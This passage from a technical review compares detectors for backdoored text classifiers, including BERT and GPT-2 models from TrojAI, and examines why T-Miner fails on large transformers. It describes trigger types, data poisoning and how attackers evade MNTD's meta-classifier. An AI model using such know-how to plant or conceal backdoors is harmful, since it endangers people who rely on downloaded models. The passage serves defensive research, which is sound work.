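The fake-news task was unusual in other ways. It had seven times as many texts as the next largest task, and candidates that worked on 60% of nonsense strings were more effective on its real texts than on those of any other task. If this made the backdoors easy to find, it could have hidden a difficulty with transformers. But the perfect score may have had nothing to do with the task, and the data fit either explanation.

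Comparisons between classifiers with the same architecture give better evidence that the task matters. The restaurant and film classifiers had identical layers, yet all three false positives were restaurant classifiers. The difference was much larger when the team trained the news-topic design to recognise spam emails. T-Miner wrongly flagged 16 of the 40 clean spam classifiers, compared with none of the 80 clean news classifiers.

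Azizi and colleagues call the spam result a side benefit, because T-Miner had detected that these classifiers are fragile. Even random changes to an email sharply reduce their accuracy. That may be useful to know, but anyone checking for tampering would still get the wrong answer for 40% of the clean spam models. T-Miner correctly flagged the 40 backdoored ones. Adding all 80 spam models to the main test would reduce T-Miner's accuracy from 99.4% to 96.6% and raise its false positive rate from 1.25% to 6.8%.

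The developers did not test how changing the architecture alone affects detection. Such a test would keep the task and triggers fixed and vary the network, for example by training an LSTM, a small transformer and BERT on the same film reviews. The developers also did not test any large pretrained transformer, although their paper names downloaded pretrained models as one way a backdoor can reach an unsuspecting user.

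## Independent re-tests on BERT- and GPT-type models: close to chance

In 2022, Liu and colleagues at Purdue and Rutgers universities ran T-Miner as a baseline for their own detector, PICCOLO. Most of the models they tested were sentiment classifiers from TrojAI rounds 5 and 6, built on DistilBERT, BERT or GPT-2. T-Miner's developers had not tried it on large pretrained transformers like these. The other 103 models were much simpler restaurant-review classifiers with GRU layers. Because T-Miner took about 50 minutes per transformer, the team ran it on random samples of 100 models per architecture for the two TrojAI test sets.

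| Models | Backdoored models T-Miner caught | Clean models T-Miner flagged | T-Miner accuracy | PICCOLO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 training, DistilBERT | 30 of 360 (8%) | 4 of 226 | 0.430 | 0.894 |
| Round 5 training, BERT | 41 of 211 (19%) | 6 of 223 | 0.594 | 0.898 |
| Round 5 training, GPT-2 | 34 of 257 (13%) | 16 of 221 | 0.500 | 0.877 |
| Round 5 test, DistilBERT | 9 of 50 (18%) | 2 of 50 | 0.57 | 0.885 |
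| Round 5 test, BERT | 11 of 50 (22%) | 3 of 50 | 0.58 | 0.873 |
| Round 5 test, GPT-2 | 7 of 50 (14%) | 1 of 50 | 0.56 | 0.858 |
| Round 6 training, DistilBERT | 2 of 12 (17%) | 3 of 12 | 0.458 | 0.917 |
| Round 6 training, GPT-2 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 2 of 12 | 0.542 | 0.917 |
| Round 6 test, DistilBERT | 4 of 50 (8%) | 1 of 50 | 0.53 | 0.917 |
| Round 6 test, GPT-2 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 of 50 | 0.51 | 0.896 |
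| Restaurant reviews, GRU | 56 of 64 (88%) | 4 of 39 | 0.883 | 0.942 |

PICCOLO ran on the full test sets, so in those rows the two accuracy columns don't cover exactly the same models.

### T-Miner missed backdoors and raised few false alarms

Across the transformer rows, T-Miner caught 146 of 1,102 backdoored models (13%) and wrongly flagged 42 of 944 clean ones (4%). Of its 998 errors, 956 were missed backdoors. At these rates, a search of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, would find about one of the 10 and raise about 44 false alarms.

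If we give the clean and backdoored classes equal weight, T-Miner's accuracy on the round 5 training models is 53% for DistilBERT, 58% for BERT and 53% for GPT-2. The unweighted accuracy of 0.430 on DistilBERT is below 0.5 because that set had many more backdoored models than clean ones. Calling every model clean would have scored only 0.386.

T-Miner did slightly better than chance in round 5, where it flagged 13% of the backdoored models and 4% of the clean ones. With about 1,800 models, that gap is very unlikely to be due to luck. There was hardly any gap in round 6, where T-Miner flagged 14 of 124 backdoored models and 10 of 124 clean ones.

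TrojAI used some triggers that Azizi and colleagues never tried, including single characters and sentences of more than 30 words. Breaking down the results by trigger type helps show how much this mattered.

| Trigger | T-Miner, round 5 | T-Miner, round 6 | PICCOLO, round 5 | PICCOLO, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 79 of 263 (30%) | 7 of 36 (19%) | 271 of 283 (96%) | 55 of 59 (93%) |
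| One word | 21 of 99 (21%) | 4 of 36 (11%) | 96 of 116 (83%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Phrase or sentence | 6 of 211 (3%) | 3 of 52 (6%) | 165 of 241 (68%) | 140 of 166 (84%) |
| Several triggers in one model | 26 of 405 (6%) | none in this round | 408 of 440 (93%) | none in this round |

T-Miner clearly had more trouble with long triggers, but it also caught only 25 of 135 models with one-word triggers, so long triggers don't explain the failure. In the developers' main test, it caught all 60 models with one-word triggers. T-Miner also caught only 11% of the round 5 models whose trigger worked anywhere in a text, so the failure isn't explained by the fact that some TrojAI triggers work only in the first or second half.

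Liu and colleagues also checked whether each method had found any of the real trigger words in the 24 backdoored models of the round 6 training set. For T-Miner, they ranked words by how often its generator inserted them, and a trigger word was in the top 100 for only one model. For PICCOLO, a trigger word was in the top 100 for 23 models and in the top 20 for 21.

T-Miner still flagged five of those 24 models. It also flagged five of the 24 clean models in the same set, so some of the correct verdicts probably had nothing to do with the backdoor. The ranking isn't enough to confirm this, because T-Miner needs only one unusual phrase to flag a model, and a rarely inserted trigger word could supply it.

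On the model with the trigger "immensity", for example, T-Miner's generator added "minority" to one random string, "concord" to another and "robbers" to a third. These words had attack success rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3, compared with 1.0 for the real trigger. The diversity loss should have pushed the generator towards one change that works on every input, but it did not in these examples.

### Other methods found these backdoors

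PICCOLO works by trigger inversion. It inserts an unknown word into the defender's clean sentences and represents that word as a list of about 7,000 weights, one for each word in a dictionary. A fixed table converts dictionary words into tokens, so the weights define a blend of token embeddings, much like T-Miner's soft words. Optimisation raises the weights of words that push the sentences into the target class. Because each weight applies to a whole word, a word's tokens always gain or lose weight together. PICCOLO rescales the weights to add up to one only once every 30 rounds of optimisation, which lets the weights of real trigger words grow further above the others.

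PICCOLO then tries the top-ranked words on the clean sentences, singly and in pairs, and declares a backdoor if any of them has an attack success rate above 0.9. Parts of a long trigger often fail this test, so PICCOLO also measures how much the features that reveal a word's presence inside the model overlap with those that drive the classification. A score above 170 counts as a backdoor. One round 6 model had a seven-word trigger ending in "judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it worked reliably. The word "belief" scored 193 on the second test, while the highest score in a clean model used for comparison was 119. Without this second test, PICCOLO's accuracy on the round 6 test set dropped from 0.907 to 0.769.

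*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searches over tokens instead of words. The method inserts ten unknown tokens, each a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary. A temperature λ controls how mixed the blend is, with a token of score w getting a share proportional to exp(w/λ). If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 2.7 times the share of the second at λ = 1, and about 22,000 times at λ = 0.1. A high temperature makes the search smooth, but it tends to end at blends that match no real token. A low temperature forces a choice of real tokens but leaves the search stuck in poor solutions. The method therefore starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the current blend reliably produces the target class. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a fixed limit, and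 adds random noise before searching again. It classifies the suspect model as backdoored if the final loss is below a threshold. In trials with 40 models for each of three tasks, accuracy was between 0.925 and 0.975, but fell to about 0.6 when the temperature changes were removed.

This method, called dynamic bound-scaling, had an accuracy of 0.958 on the round 6 training models and 0.954 on the test models. Shen and colleagues also built a detector from the 2019 trigger search by Wallace's team, and it scored 0.868 and 0.854 on the same two sets. The backdoors were therefore not especially well hidden. A run on NIST's own machines also gave outside confirmation of PICCOLO, with an AUC of 0.943 on the round 6 test set.

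Shen and colleagues report that T-Miner reached accuracies of 0.500 and 0.520 on round 6 and took about 3,075 seconds per model, compared with 200 for their own method. These results probably aren't from a second re-test. Yingqi Liu and Guangyu Shen share first authorship of both this paper and the PICCOLO paper, where the counts come to 24 correct verdicts out of 48 on the training set and 104 out of 200 on the test set, exactly 0.500 and 0.520. Both papers also ran T-Miner on a total of 248 models.

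The inversion methods used clean sentences and, in Shen's tests, a model known to be clean, which steered the search away from words that would sway any sentiment classifier. T-Miner uses neither. Shen's team also set its threshold using a quarter of the labelled training models. Their results show that a defender with these resources could find the backdoors, but not that T-Miner should have found them with random strings alone.

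PICCOLO also depends on its dictionary. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers made of words outside it, PICCOLO caught 53% to 58% of the models. With larger dictionaries that included those words, it caught 83% to 87%.

### The GRU models as a control

The same team got 88% accuracy from T-Miner on the GRU classifiers (last row of the first table). This is the best evidence that T-Miner's poor results on BERT- and GPT-type models didn't come from a faulty installation or careless settings, as can happen when a team tests a rival's tool.

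Liu and colleagues call these 103 models "T-miner models", which is confusing because Azizi and colleagues used GRU layers only in the generator. According to the appendix to the PICCOLO paper, the Purdue team trained the models itself, on Yelp restaurant reviews. The paper also says that T-Miner scored below its published accuracy because the published results cover "only a subset of the models", which is hard to reconcile with the team having trained the models itself.

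The control test on GRU models is fairly convincing evidence that T-Miner was installed correctly. T-Miner found most of the backdoors and raised about as many false alarms as it had on the developers' own restaurant classifiers. The control is less useful for isolating the effect of architecture, because the GRU models also differed from the TrojAI models in their training data and triggers and contained no pretrained network.

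Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA, a method for finding inputs that fool text models, into a third detector, which searches for triggers. Its accuracy was 0.932 on the GRU models and between 0.646 and 0.792 on the transformers. PICCOLO's accuracy fell from 0.942 to between 0.858 and 0.917. All three detectors were less accurate on the TrojAI models, but T-Miner lost far more accuracy than the other two.

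It is not fully clear how the team ran T-Miner. Both Purdue papers say it judges a model by the attack success rate of the words it generates, and neither mentions the outlier test in the hidden layer. Skipping that test probably doesn't explain the 956 misses, because any phrase that passed the filter would then count as a backdoor, which should produce more flags. A stricter success threshold could cause misses, but neither paper gives the threshold or any of T-Miner's other settings. The introduction to the team's public code repository, PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection*, mentions the code for the team's TrojAI entries but no version of T-Miner.

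The labelling errors in round 5 matter less because they affected supposedly clean models, so they can't explain why T-Miner missed the backdoored ones. T-Miner also did no better in round 6.

### Tests from outside Purdue

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues at Stony Brook University and IBM got similar results in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022). They ran T-Miner on 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers they had trained themselves, about half of them backdoored.

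| Training texts | Models | T-Miner accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 900 | 0.54 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 200 | 0.67 |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 0.60 |
| Amazon reviews | 75 | 0.64 |

The average accuracy, weighted by the number of models, is 57%. That is a little better than in the Purdue tests, perhaps partly because no trigger was longer than three words. These short triggers make the test closer to T-Miner's original conditions than TrojAI was, but the accuracy was still more than 40 percentage points below the developers' result. Lyu's team doesn't separate missed backdoors from false alarms, so only the Purdue counts show which kind of error T-Miner made.

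The same team also tested T-Miner on BERT with three types of classifier on top, using 150 models of each type. Its accuracy was 60% with a single linear layer, 60% with LSTM layers and 58% with GRU layers. Recurrent layers at the end of the network therefore made little difference, which is consistent with the Purdue results for round 5, where the backdoors were in LSTM or GRU layers above an unmodified transformer.

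Lyu's team was also promoting its own detector, AttenTD, which inserts words into clean sentences and checks for attention heads that shift their focus to the inserted word. It scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on the models in the table. But the team took its triggers from a published list of neutral words, and AttenTD's candidate words were neutral words that appear to come from the same source, so they may have included many of the real triggers.

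AttenTD also did poorly in a later re-test. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, ran three older detectors on sentence classifiers from a later TrojAI collection, which were built on RoBERTa, DistilBERT or ELECTRA. AttenTD's AUC was 0.60, although three of its four developers were on the team. PICCOLO's was 0.87 and T-Miner's was 0.50. The T-Miner figure is weak evidence, because a limit on vocabulary size meant that the team could run it only on the 19 ELECTRA models. AttenTD's result is more informative because it shows that a detector can lose most of its accuracy on a new collection even when the models are still transformers.

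The most recent comparison, *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025), describes T-Miner but does not include it among the five methods tested against its own detector, SemInv. SemInv adds a preference for fluent text to trigger inversion, and it scored 0.942 on the round 6 test set. Its reported margin over PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling was 1.84%, which puts the better of those two methods at about 0.92. Xie and colleagues work in Chongqing and Singapore and had no stake in those two methods, so this is good evidence that trigger inversion finds most of the round 6 backdoors.

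## Why the generator fails on a different architecture

T-Miner made no errors on 80 small transformer classifiers, but it caught only 13% of the backdoored DistilBERT, BERT and GPT-2 models in the Purdue tests. Both groups use attention, so attention alone can't explain the failure. The groups differ in size, pretraining, use of subword tokens and, in TrojAI, triggers. No published test of T-Miner varies these factors one at a time, but the counts are detailed enough to rule out some explanations and weaken others.

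### The trigger words never appear

T-Miner can miss a backdoor in three ways. The generator may never produce a trigger word, the phrases it produces may fail the 60% filter, or the phrases that pass may not stand out in the hidden layer.

On the large models, the failure seems to start with the generator. In their main test, Azizi and colleagues found at least one trigger word among the generated phrases for each of the 240 backdoored models. But in the round 6 training set, only one of 24 backdoored models had a trigger word among the generator's 100 most frequent insertions. For some of the others, Liu and colleagues found no trigger word in the full list of insertions.

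For the model with the trigger "immensity", for example, T-Miner's generator found neither the trigger nor a fairly good substitute. The words it added to three random strings had attack success rates of 0.3 or less, while GBDA, the other method that Liu's team adapted for comparison, found tokens with a rate of 0.7. A phrase that strong would probably have passed T-Miner's filter, although the filter uses nonsense strings instead of real sentences.

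A strict filter or an unsuitable outlier rule can't cause a miss if the trigger word never reaches those steps. But this evidence comes from only 24 models, and a rarely inserted trigger word can go unnoticed in the ranking, so the later steps may still cause some of the misses.

### Trigger words that split into pieces

BERT's tokeniser splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", so a generator that writes one token at a time has to put all three next to each other in the right order. Each piece replaces an original token, which raises the reconstruction loss, and the classification loss may not fall much until the whole word is there. Top-K search helps little because each variant changes only one token, so if two of the three pieces are wrong, no variant will contain the word.

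GBDA had this problem on the same model. When Liu and colleagues used it to optimise three neighbouring tokens at once, all three positions ended up with nearly the same blend of "im", "van" and "duty". The method did not link the tokens within a word. PICCOLO gives each whole word a single weight, and with that change the search recovered "im", "men" and "sity" in order.

Liu and colleagues also found that, among the models they tested whose triggers had at least one split word, T-Miner failed on 283 of 326 in round 5 and 79 of 90 in round 6. These figures mean little without T-Miner's miss rate on the other backdoored models, which we can calculate by subtracting these counts from the totals.

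| Backdoored models missed | Trigger has a split word | All other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| T-Miner, round 5 | 283 of 326 (87%) | 563 of 652 (86%) |
| T-Miner, round 6 | 79 of 90 (88%) | 31 of 34 (91%) |
| GBDA, round 5 | 197 of 357 (55%) | 200 of 725 (28%) |
| GBDA, round 6 | 70 of 187 (37%) | 12 of 76 (16%) |

Split words roughly doubled GBDA's miss rate but made almost no difference to T-Miner's. (This assumes that "fails to generate triggers" in the PICCOLO paper means that T-Miner missed the backdoor.) T-Miner also missed 184 of 263 single-character triggers in round 5, although these are normally one token. Split words therefore can't be the main reason for its failure. They may still be an obstacle, because T-Miner missed so many of the other models that it had little room to do worse.

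Liu and colleagues tested how tokenisation affects their own detector, PICCOLO, by making it search over tokens instead of words. Its accuracy on the round 6 test set fell from 0.907 to 0.819. On DistilBERT, missed backdoors rose from 14 to 33 out of 120. On GPT-2, PICCOLO missed 13 with either search, and all of the lost accuracy came from false alarms. These rose from 12 to 26 because some strings of tokens that form no word can flip a clean model's predictions. Even the weakened version did far better than T-Miner. The dynamic bound-scaling method of Shen and colleagues also searches over tokens and scored 0.954 on the same set, so a detector can find these backdoors without searching over whole words.

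### Nonsense text and soft words

Subword tokens may do more damage through T-Miner's training text. In the developers' tests, the random strings in that text contained whole words. With a subword vocabulary, they look like "Bubba ##ango bieseged ##meister", an example from Liu and colleagues. The "##" marks a token that should continue the word before it. The ordinary text used to pretrain a network probably contains almost nothing like this.

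The generator learns only from how the suspect model classifies nonsense strings, so if the trigger doesn't work inside them, the generator has almost nothing to find. Azizi and colleagues checked that these strings could substitute for real text, but only on their own small models. The re-tests don't report the same check for BERT or GPT-2, although it would only require inserting each known trigger into a few hundred random strings and counting how many change class. PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling both use real sentences, so their success fits this explanation, but they differ from T-Miner in too many other ways to confirm it.

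T-Miner's soft words, which are blends of tokens, are another possible problem. Shen and colleagues point out that language models learn only from the embeddings of real tokens, so their behaviour on blends is largely undefined. A blend can easily push a model to the target class even if none of its tokens would. When they removed the temperature changes that force each blend towards a single token, their detector still caught 95% of the backdoored models in one of three tasks. But its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) fell from 1.00 to 0.56, because blends worked on clean models too.

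In T-Miner, the same weakness should cause missed backdoors instead of false alarms. T-Miner trains its generator with blends but tests only the real words it then chooses. If a blend works but its top word doesn't, the filter rejects the candidate. That would explain why T-Miner missed so many backdoors while rarely flagging clean models, and why it proposed weak words such as "concord". The problem could well be worse in BERT because its embeddings have far more room between real tokens, with 768 dimensions compared with 100 in the developers' LSTMs and 32 in their transformers. This is one of the more promising explanations, but it is still an inference. A direct test would compare the suspect model's output on the generator's blends with its output on the real words that replace them.

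### Size and the strength of the signal

Shen and colleagues say that T-Miner "may not scale well to large transformer models", but they don't test why. One possible reason is that passing back through a large network leaves the gradient too weak or noisy to train the generator.

Some useful gradient must pass through these models, because PICCOLO, GBDA and dynamic bound-scaling all rely on it and find most of the backdoors. However, these methods have an easier task, since they adjust the weights for only a few inserted words or tokens, whereas T-Miner has to train a whole encoder and decoder to make the right change to any string. A gradient good enough for a direct search may not be good enough to train a generator.

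T-Miner did worse on DistilBERT than on BERT, even though DistilBERT is smaller, which suggests that size isn't the main problem. Of the backdoored models in the round 5 training and test sets combined, it caught 39 of 410 DistilBERT models (10%) and 52 of 261 BERT models (20%). This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two groups may have had different mixes of triggers.

The larger vocabulary doesn't seem to be enough to explain the failure either. With the settings T-Miner's developers used, the 5,000 labelled strings would contain each of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens about 2.5 times on average. The average was about 3.8 for the developers' news classifiers, and T-Miner classified all 160 of them correctly.

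Whether a search of a large transformer succeeds can also depend on the kind of backdoor and on what the optimiser is looking for. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues studied backdoors that make a pretrained network produce a fixed output vector, whatever task someone later trains it for. PICCOLO's search rarely converged on these. Wei's team attributes this partly to the word-encoding layers that PICCOLO adds in front of the transformer, which make the network deeper and harder to optimise. Their method searches for the unusual output vector instead of the trigger words, and it was 92.8% accurate on 960 models.

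The location of the backdoor within the network matters less. In TrojAI round 5, it was in the recurrent classifier, above an unchanged transformer. For their 2022 tests, Lyu and colleagues modified NIST's code so that the poisoned training also changed the transformer, and T-Miner still averaged only 57% accuracy. T-Miner's difficulty was in finding the triggers, which had strong effects inside those models once they were in the text. In 79% of the backdoored IMDB models, inserting the trigger made at least one attention head switch its focus from a sentiment word to the trigger, compared with 10% of clean models.

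### Partial triggers and the hidden layer

On the developers' models, T-Miner usually needed only one word of a longer trigger. A large transformer may require more of the trigger, because it processes each word in context. In the round 6 model whose seven-word trigger ends in "judgements belief", no single word or pair works reliably, but "discern belief commentator" does. T-Miner would have had to put at least three of the seven words into one phrase. In its developers' main test, it recovered three or more words for only 4 of the 120 models with three- or four-word triggers.

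Context probably accounts for some of the missed phrases, but not for most of T-Miner's failure. Without its extra test for partial triggers, PICCOLO relies on single words and pairs, and it still detected 145 of 240 backdoored models in the round 6 test set. One or two words were therefore enough to detect at least 60% of those models, yet T-Miner detected only 9 of the 100 it was run on.

An attacker can also deliberately make partial triggers useless. In the SOS attack, the attacker adds pieces of the trigger to training texts with correct labels, so the model learns to respond only to the complete phrase. Dynamic bound-scaling was 87.5% accurate on SOS models, compared with 95% and 100% on models from the two other special attacks that Shen's team tried.

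The outlier test may not work on BERT either. Liu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell whether a sentence contained a particular word, using only BERT's summary of the sentence, a list of 768 numbers. For each word they used 2,000 sentences with the word and 2,000 without, and held back 400 of these for testing. Average accuracy over 500 random words was above 90%. If ordinary words are this easy to detect in BERT's summary, a trigger may not show up as an outlier in T-Miner's clustering step. The outlier test probably doesn't explain the Purdue results, though, because neither Purdue paper mentions using it.

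### The re-testers' explanations

Liu and colleagues argue that a generator has to learn the distribution of possible triggers, which requires training data that covers it. Since a trigger can be almost any character, word, sentence or style, they consider this very difficult. As evidence, they show that T-Miner changes different inputs in different ways, although a trigger should be a single change that works on all of them.

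This argument doesn't fit T-Miner very well. Its training data contains no examples of triggers, apart from chance appearances of single words, yet it found at least part of each of the 240 triggers in the developers' main test. Poor coverage should also have hurt it on the Purdue team's GRU models, but it caught 88% of the backdoors there. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible: when there are more possible changes, the generator may have more trouble finding one that works everywhere.

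The varying changes show that the generator failed to settle, but not why. The diversity loss may have been too weak for the new models, for instance. A weak loss alone probably wouldn't explain the failure, because T-Miner still caught 34 of 50 backdoored models when Azizi and colleagues removed this loss.

In their 2022 paper, Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to tokenisation and a design intended for time-series models, by which they mean recurrent networks. But T-Miner's recurrent generator worked on the small transformers, so a mismatch between recurrence and attention can't fully explain the failure. In a 2024 paper, Lyu and colleagues argue more broadly that detectors that reconstruct triggers or depend on internal features may need a new design or new settings for each architecture. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats that such detectors,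 including T-Miner, depend on architecture-specific designs or settings.

New settings for T-Miner might well help. Azizi and colleagues used the same loss weights for all five of their tasks, and the Purdue papers don't mention retuning them for larger models. But Liu and colleagues report that at least two TrojAI teams, including their own, applied T-Miner to rounds 5 to 7. The teams had good reason to look for settings that worked and discussed their progress every week, so an easy fix is less likely, though the paper doesn't include the other team's results.

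### Were the TrojAI triggers simply harder?

The triggers, rather than the architecture, might explain why T-Miner failed. Some TrojAI triggers were much longer than any T-Miner's developers had tried, some worked only in one half of a text, and many models had several triggers.

Trigger length clearly mattered, but T-Miner also missed most of the TrojAI models with one-word triggers. It did poorly on Lyu's BERT models as well, which had only short triggers.

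Triggers that depend on position may be a more serious problem. T-Miner's filter inserts each candidate at a random place, so a trigger that works only in the first half of a text would succeed about half the time and fail the 60% threshold. The developers didn't test this. Their "location-specific" attack instead scatters the words of a trigger through the text, as when "healthy", "morning" and "sausage" appear at different points in a restaurant review. T-Miner caught all 50 models backdoored this way.

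In round 6, however, T-Miner caught 6 of the 47 models whose trigger worked in only one half of the text (13%) and 8 of the 77 whose trigger worked anywhere (10%). If it had been finding real triggers and then testing them at random positions, it should have done much better on the models whose trigger worked anywhere. It did no better, which suggests that many of its correct verdicts had little to do with the trigger. The two rates are also similar in round 5, but the PICCOLO paper's counts by position for that round don't add up to its counts by trigger type.

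Triggers that work on only one class can't explain much of the failure in these rounds, because the sentiment classifiers had just two classes, and a trigger that sends texts to the positive class has only negative texts to work on. Multiple triggers in one model don't seem to be a problem in themselves either. T-Miner detected only 26 of 405 multi-trigger models in round 5, but it detected all 50 of its developers' models that had ten triggers each.

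Harder triggers therefore made T-Miner's results worse, but most of the failure remains even with short triggers that work anywhere.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The existing tests can't separate pretraining from subword tokens, because every pretrained model in them also used subwords.

| Models | Pretrained | Vocabulary | Triggers | T-Miner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
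| Azizi and colleagues, LSTMs | No | Words | 1–4 words | Caught 200 of 200 |
| Azizi and colleagues, small transformers | No | Words | 1–4 words | Caught 40 of 40 |
| Liu and colleagues, TrojAI transformers | Yes | Subwords | One character to a long sentence | Caught 146 of 1,102 |
| Lyu and colleagues (2022), BERT | Yes | Subwords | Up to 3 words | 57% accuracy |

A factorial experiment would test every combination of the suspected causes on one task, such as classifying film reviews. It could compare three networks (an LSTM, a small transformer and a transformer the size of BERT), each with and without pretraining and with a word or subword vocabulary, which gives 12 kinds of model. Each kind would need a separate set of backdoored models for each of three trigger types: single tokens in both vocabularies, single words that the subword tokeniser splits, and phrases.

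The experiment would need 960 models, with 20 clean models of each kind and 20 backdoored models for each trigger type. At the average of 52 minutes per model that Liu and colleagues reported, T-Miner could test them all in about 830 hours, or 35 days, on one graphics card. Pretraining would take the most compute, especially for a BERT-sized network with a word vocabulary, which someone would have to train from scratch.

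If T-Miner failed whenever the vocabulary used subwords, even on an LSTM, tokenisation would be the cause after all. If it failed only on pretrained networks, whatever their vocabulary, the likely cause would be their response to nonsense text or soft words. If it failed on every large network, pretrained or not, that would suggest size was the cause. The design could also reveal combined causes, such as subwords that cause failure only in a pretrained model. It would also be useful to rerun T-Miner on the models where it failed, with real sentences in place of random strings.

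Liu and colleagues ran one part of such an experiment, but with PICCOLO. They trained 120 BERT models and 120 LSTMs on the same three datasets. Half of the models of each type had the Hidden Killer backdoor, whose trigger is a sentence structure.

| Dataset | PICCOLO's accuracy on BERT | PICCOLO's accuracy on LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 0.900 | 0.925 |
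| News topics (AG News) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Changing the network made very little difference to PICCOLO. The team didn't run T-Miner on these models, and its generator, which mostly swaps individual words, would be poorly suited to finding a trigger that is a sentence structure. Matched LSTM and BERT models with one-word triggers would be a fairer test and require far fewer resources than the full experiment.

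## Detectors trained on labelled collections of models

To build a population-trained detector, the defender turns each model in a labelled collection into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and trains a classifier on these vectors. Unlike T-Miner, the detector doesn't need to find any part of the trigger.

The numbers can come from a model's outputs or from its weights. Either way, each position in the list has to mean roughly the same thing for every model, or the classifier has no consistent pattern to learn.

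### MNTD and its shadow models

A defender who has no labelled collection can build one by training many models, called shadow models, on the same task as the suspect model. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models for each task to build its detector, MNTD.

Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, MNTD gives each backdoored shadow model a random one. It also picks the target class at random, and poisons between 5% and 50% of the training examples. For images, the formula for a poisoned example is

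x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

where x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern, m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and α is the trigger's transparency. At α = 0 the pattern replaces that part of the image, and at α = 0.9 it is a faint overlay. For film reviews, the trigger is one or two random words inserted at a random place.

The shadow models don't have to be good classifiers. In the MNTD experiments, the defender had only 2% of the training data, or about 190 sentences for film reviews. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. A detector trained on these weak models still had an AUC of 0.92 or 0.95, depending on the attack.

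MNTD feeds ten inputs, called queries, to each shadow model and joins the outputs into one vector, which has 20 numbers for a review classifier with two classes. A small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, turns this vector into a score. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the meta-classifier, using gradients that pass back through the shadow models. Without tuning the queries, the AUC fell by as much as 30 percentage points.

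For text, MNTD tunes points in the embedding space instead of sentences, so the defender needs access to the suspect model's embedding layer as well as its outputs.

### From query outputs to a verdict

Here is an invented example with two queries, two classes and a classifier with a single layer. The classifier multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 2.

| | Query 1, positive | Query 1, negative | Query 2, positive | Query 2, negative |
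|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's weight | 4 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| Output of model A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Output of model B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For model A, the score is 3.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 2 = 1.8. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts a score s into a probability, which here is 0.86. For model B, the score is −1.4 and the probability is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies A as backdoored and B as clean.

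If A and B are shadow models and these verdicts are correct, the losses are −ln 0.86 = 0.15 and −ln 0.80 = 0.22. Training can reduce both by changing the detector's weights, or by changing query 1 so that the two models' outputs differ more. Query 2 currently doesn't help distinguish the models because both respond to it in the same way.

A model whose backdoor leads to the negative class might give the opposite response to query 1, and this simple classifier would classify it as clean. MNTD's extra layer lets it learn to treat extreme outputs in either direction as suspicious.

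### MNTD's results

MNTD's developers tested it on five tasks involving images, speech, electricity use and film reviews, with 256 clean models per task and 256 backdoored models for each attack. The average AUC was 0.97. Film reviews, the only text task, had the lowest score, 0.89. The text models were convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the text, although the PICCOLO paper describes them as one-layer LSTMs. The tests included no transformers.

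MNTD needed labelled backdoored models to detect backdoors in text models. A version trained only on clean shadow models did no better than guessing on film reviews.

An attacker who has a copy of the meta-classifier can evade it by training a backdoored model to get a low score. In MNTD's tests, this always worked. To counter it, a second version of MNTD gives the meta-classifier random weights, which the attacker can't know, and tunes only the queries. On film reviews, this version had an AUC of 0.97 against ordinary backdoors, higher than the standard version's, and 0.95 against attackers who tried to evade it.

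### Universal Litmus Patterns, and a test on BERT

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) used nearly the same design for image classifiers. They learned up to ten images, the litmus patterns, and trained a linear classifier on the networks' outputs for these images. They trained about 2,000 networks for most of their datasets. They used ten of their 20 triggers in the training networks and the other ten in the test networks. With ten patterns, the AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. Ten random images gave 0.86 on handwritten digits but only 0.54 to 0.59 on harder datasets, so most of the benefit came from learning the patterns.

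Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a mixture of many possible triggers. An image network responds to a familiar feature almost wherever it appears, so a network with a backdoor is likely to respond to something in the mixture. Because this explanation depends on how image networks work, it gives little reason to expect the same success with text.

In their 2022 tests on 1,375 BERT models, Lyu and colleagues also ran Universal Litmus Patterns and a classifier that reads the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input. Universal Litmus Patterns was 47% to 68% accurate on the four datasets, averaging 64% when weighted by number of models. The Jacobian classifier averaged 67%. Both did slightly better than T-Miner's 57%, but neither would be much use in practice.

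Lyu and colleagues blame the discrete tokens of text, since these methods expect continuous inputs. The paper doesn't report how many labelled models either classifier was trained on, so a small training set may also have contributed.

### TABDet

TABDet, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses ordinary phrases instead of learned queries. It takes 62,599 five-word phrases from a Google Books collection and inserts each one at two positions in eight clean texts. It then records the suspect model's confidence in certain answers, including the correct one.

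TABDet doesn't need to try the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. When Lyu and colleagues inserted two words from a longer trigger, the accuracy of backdoored sentence classifiers fell from 97% to 20%. The full trigger lowered it to 2%.

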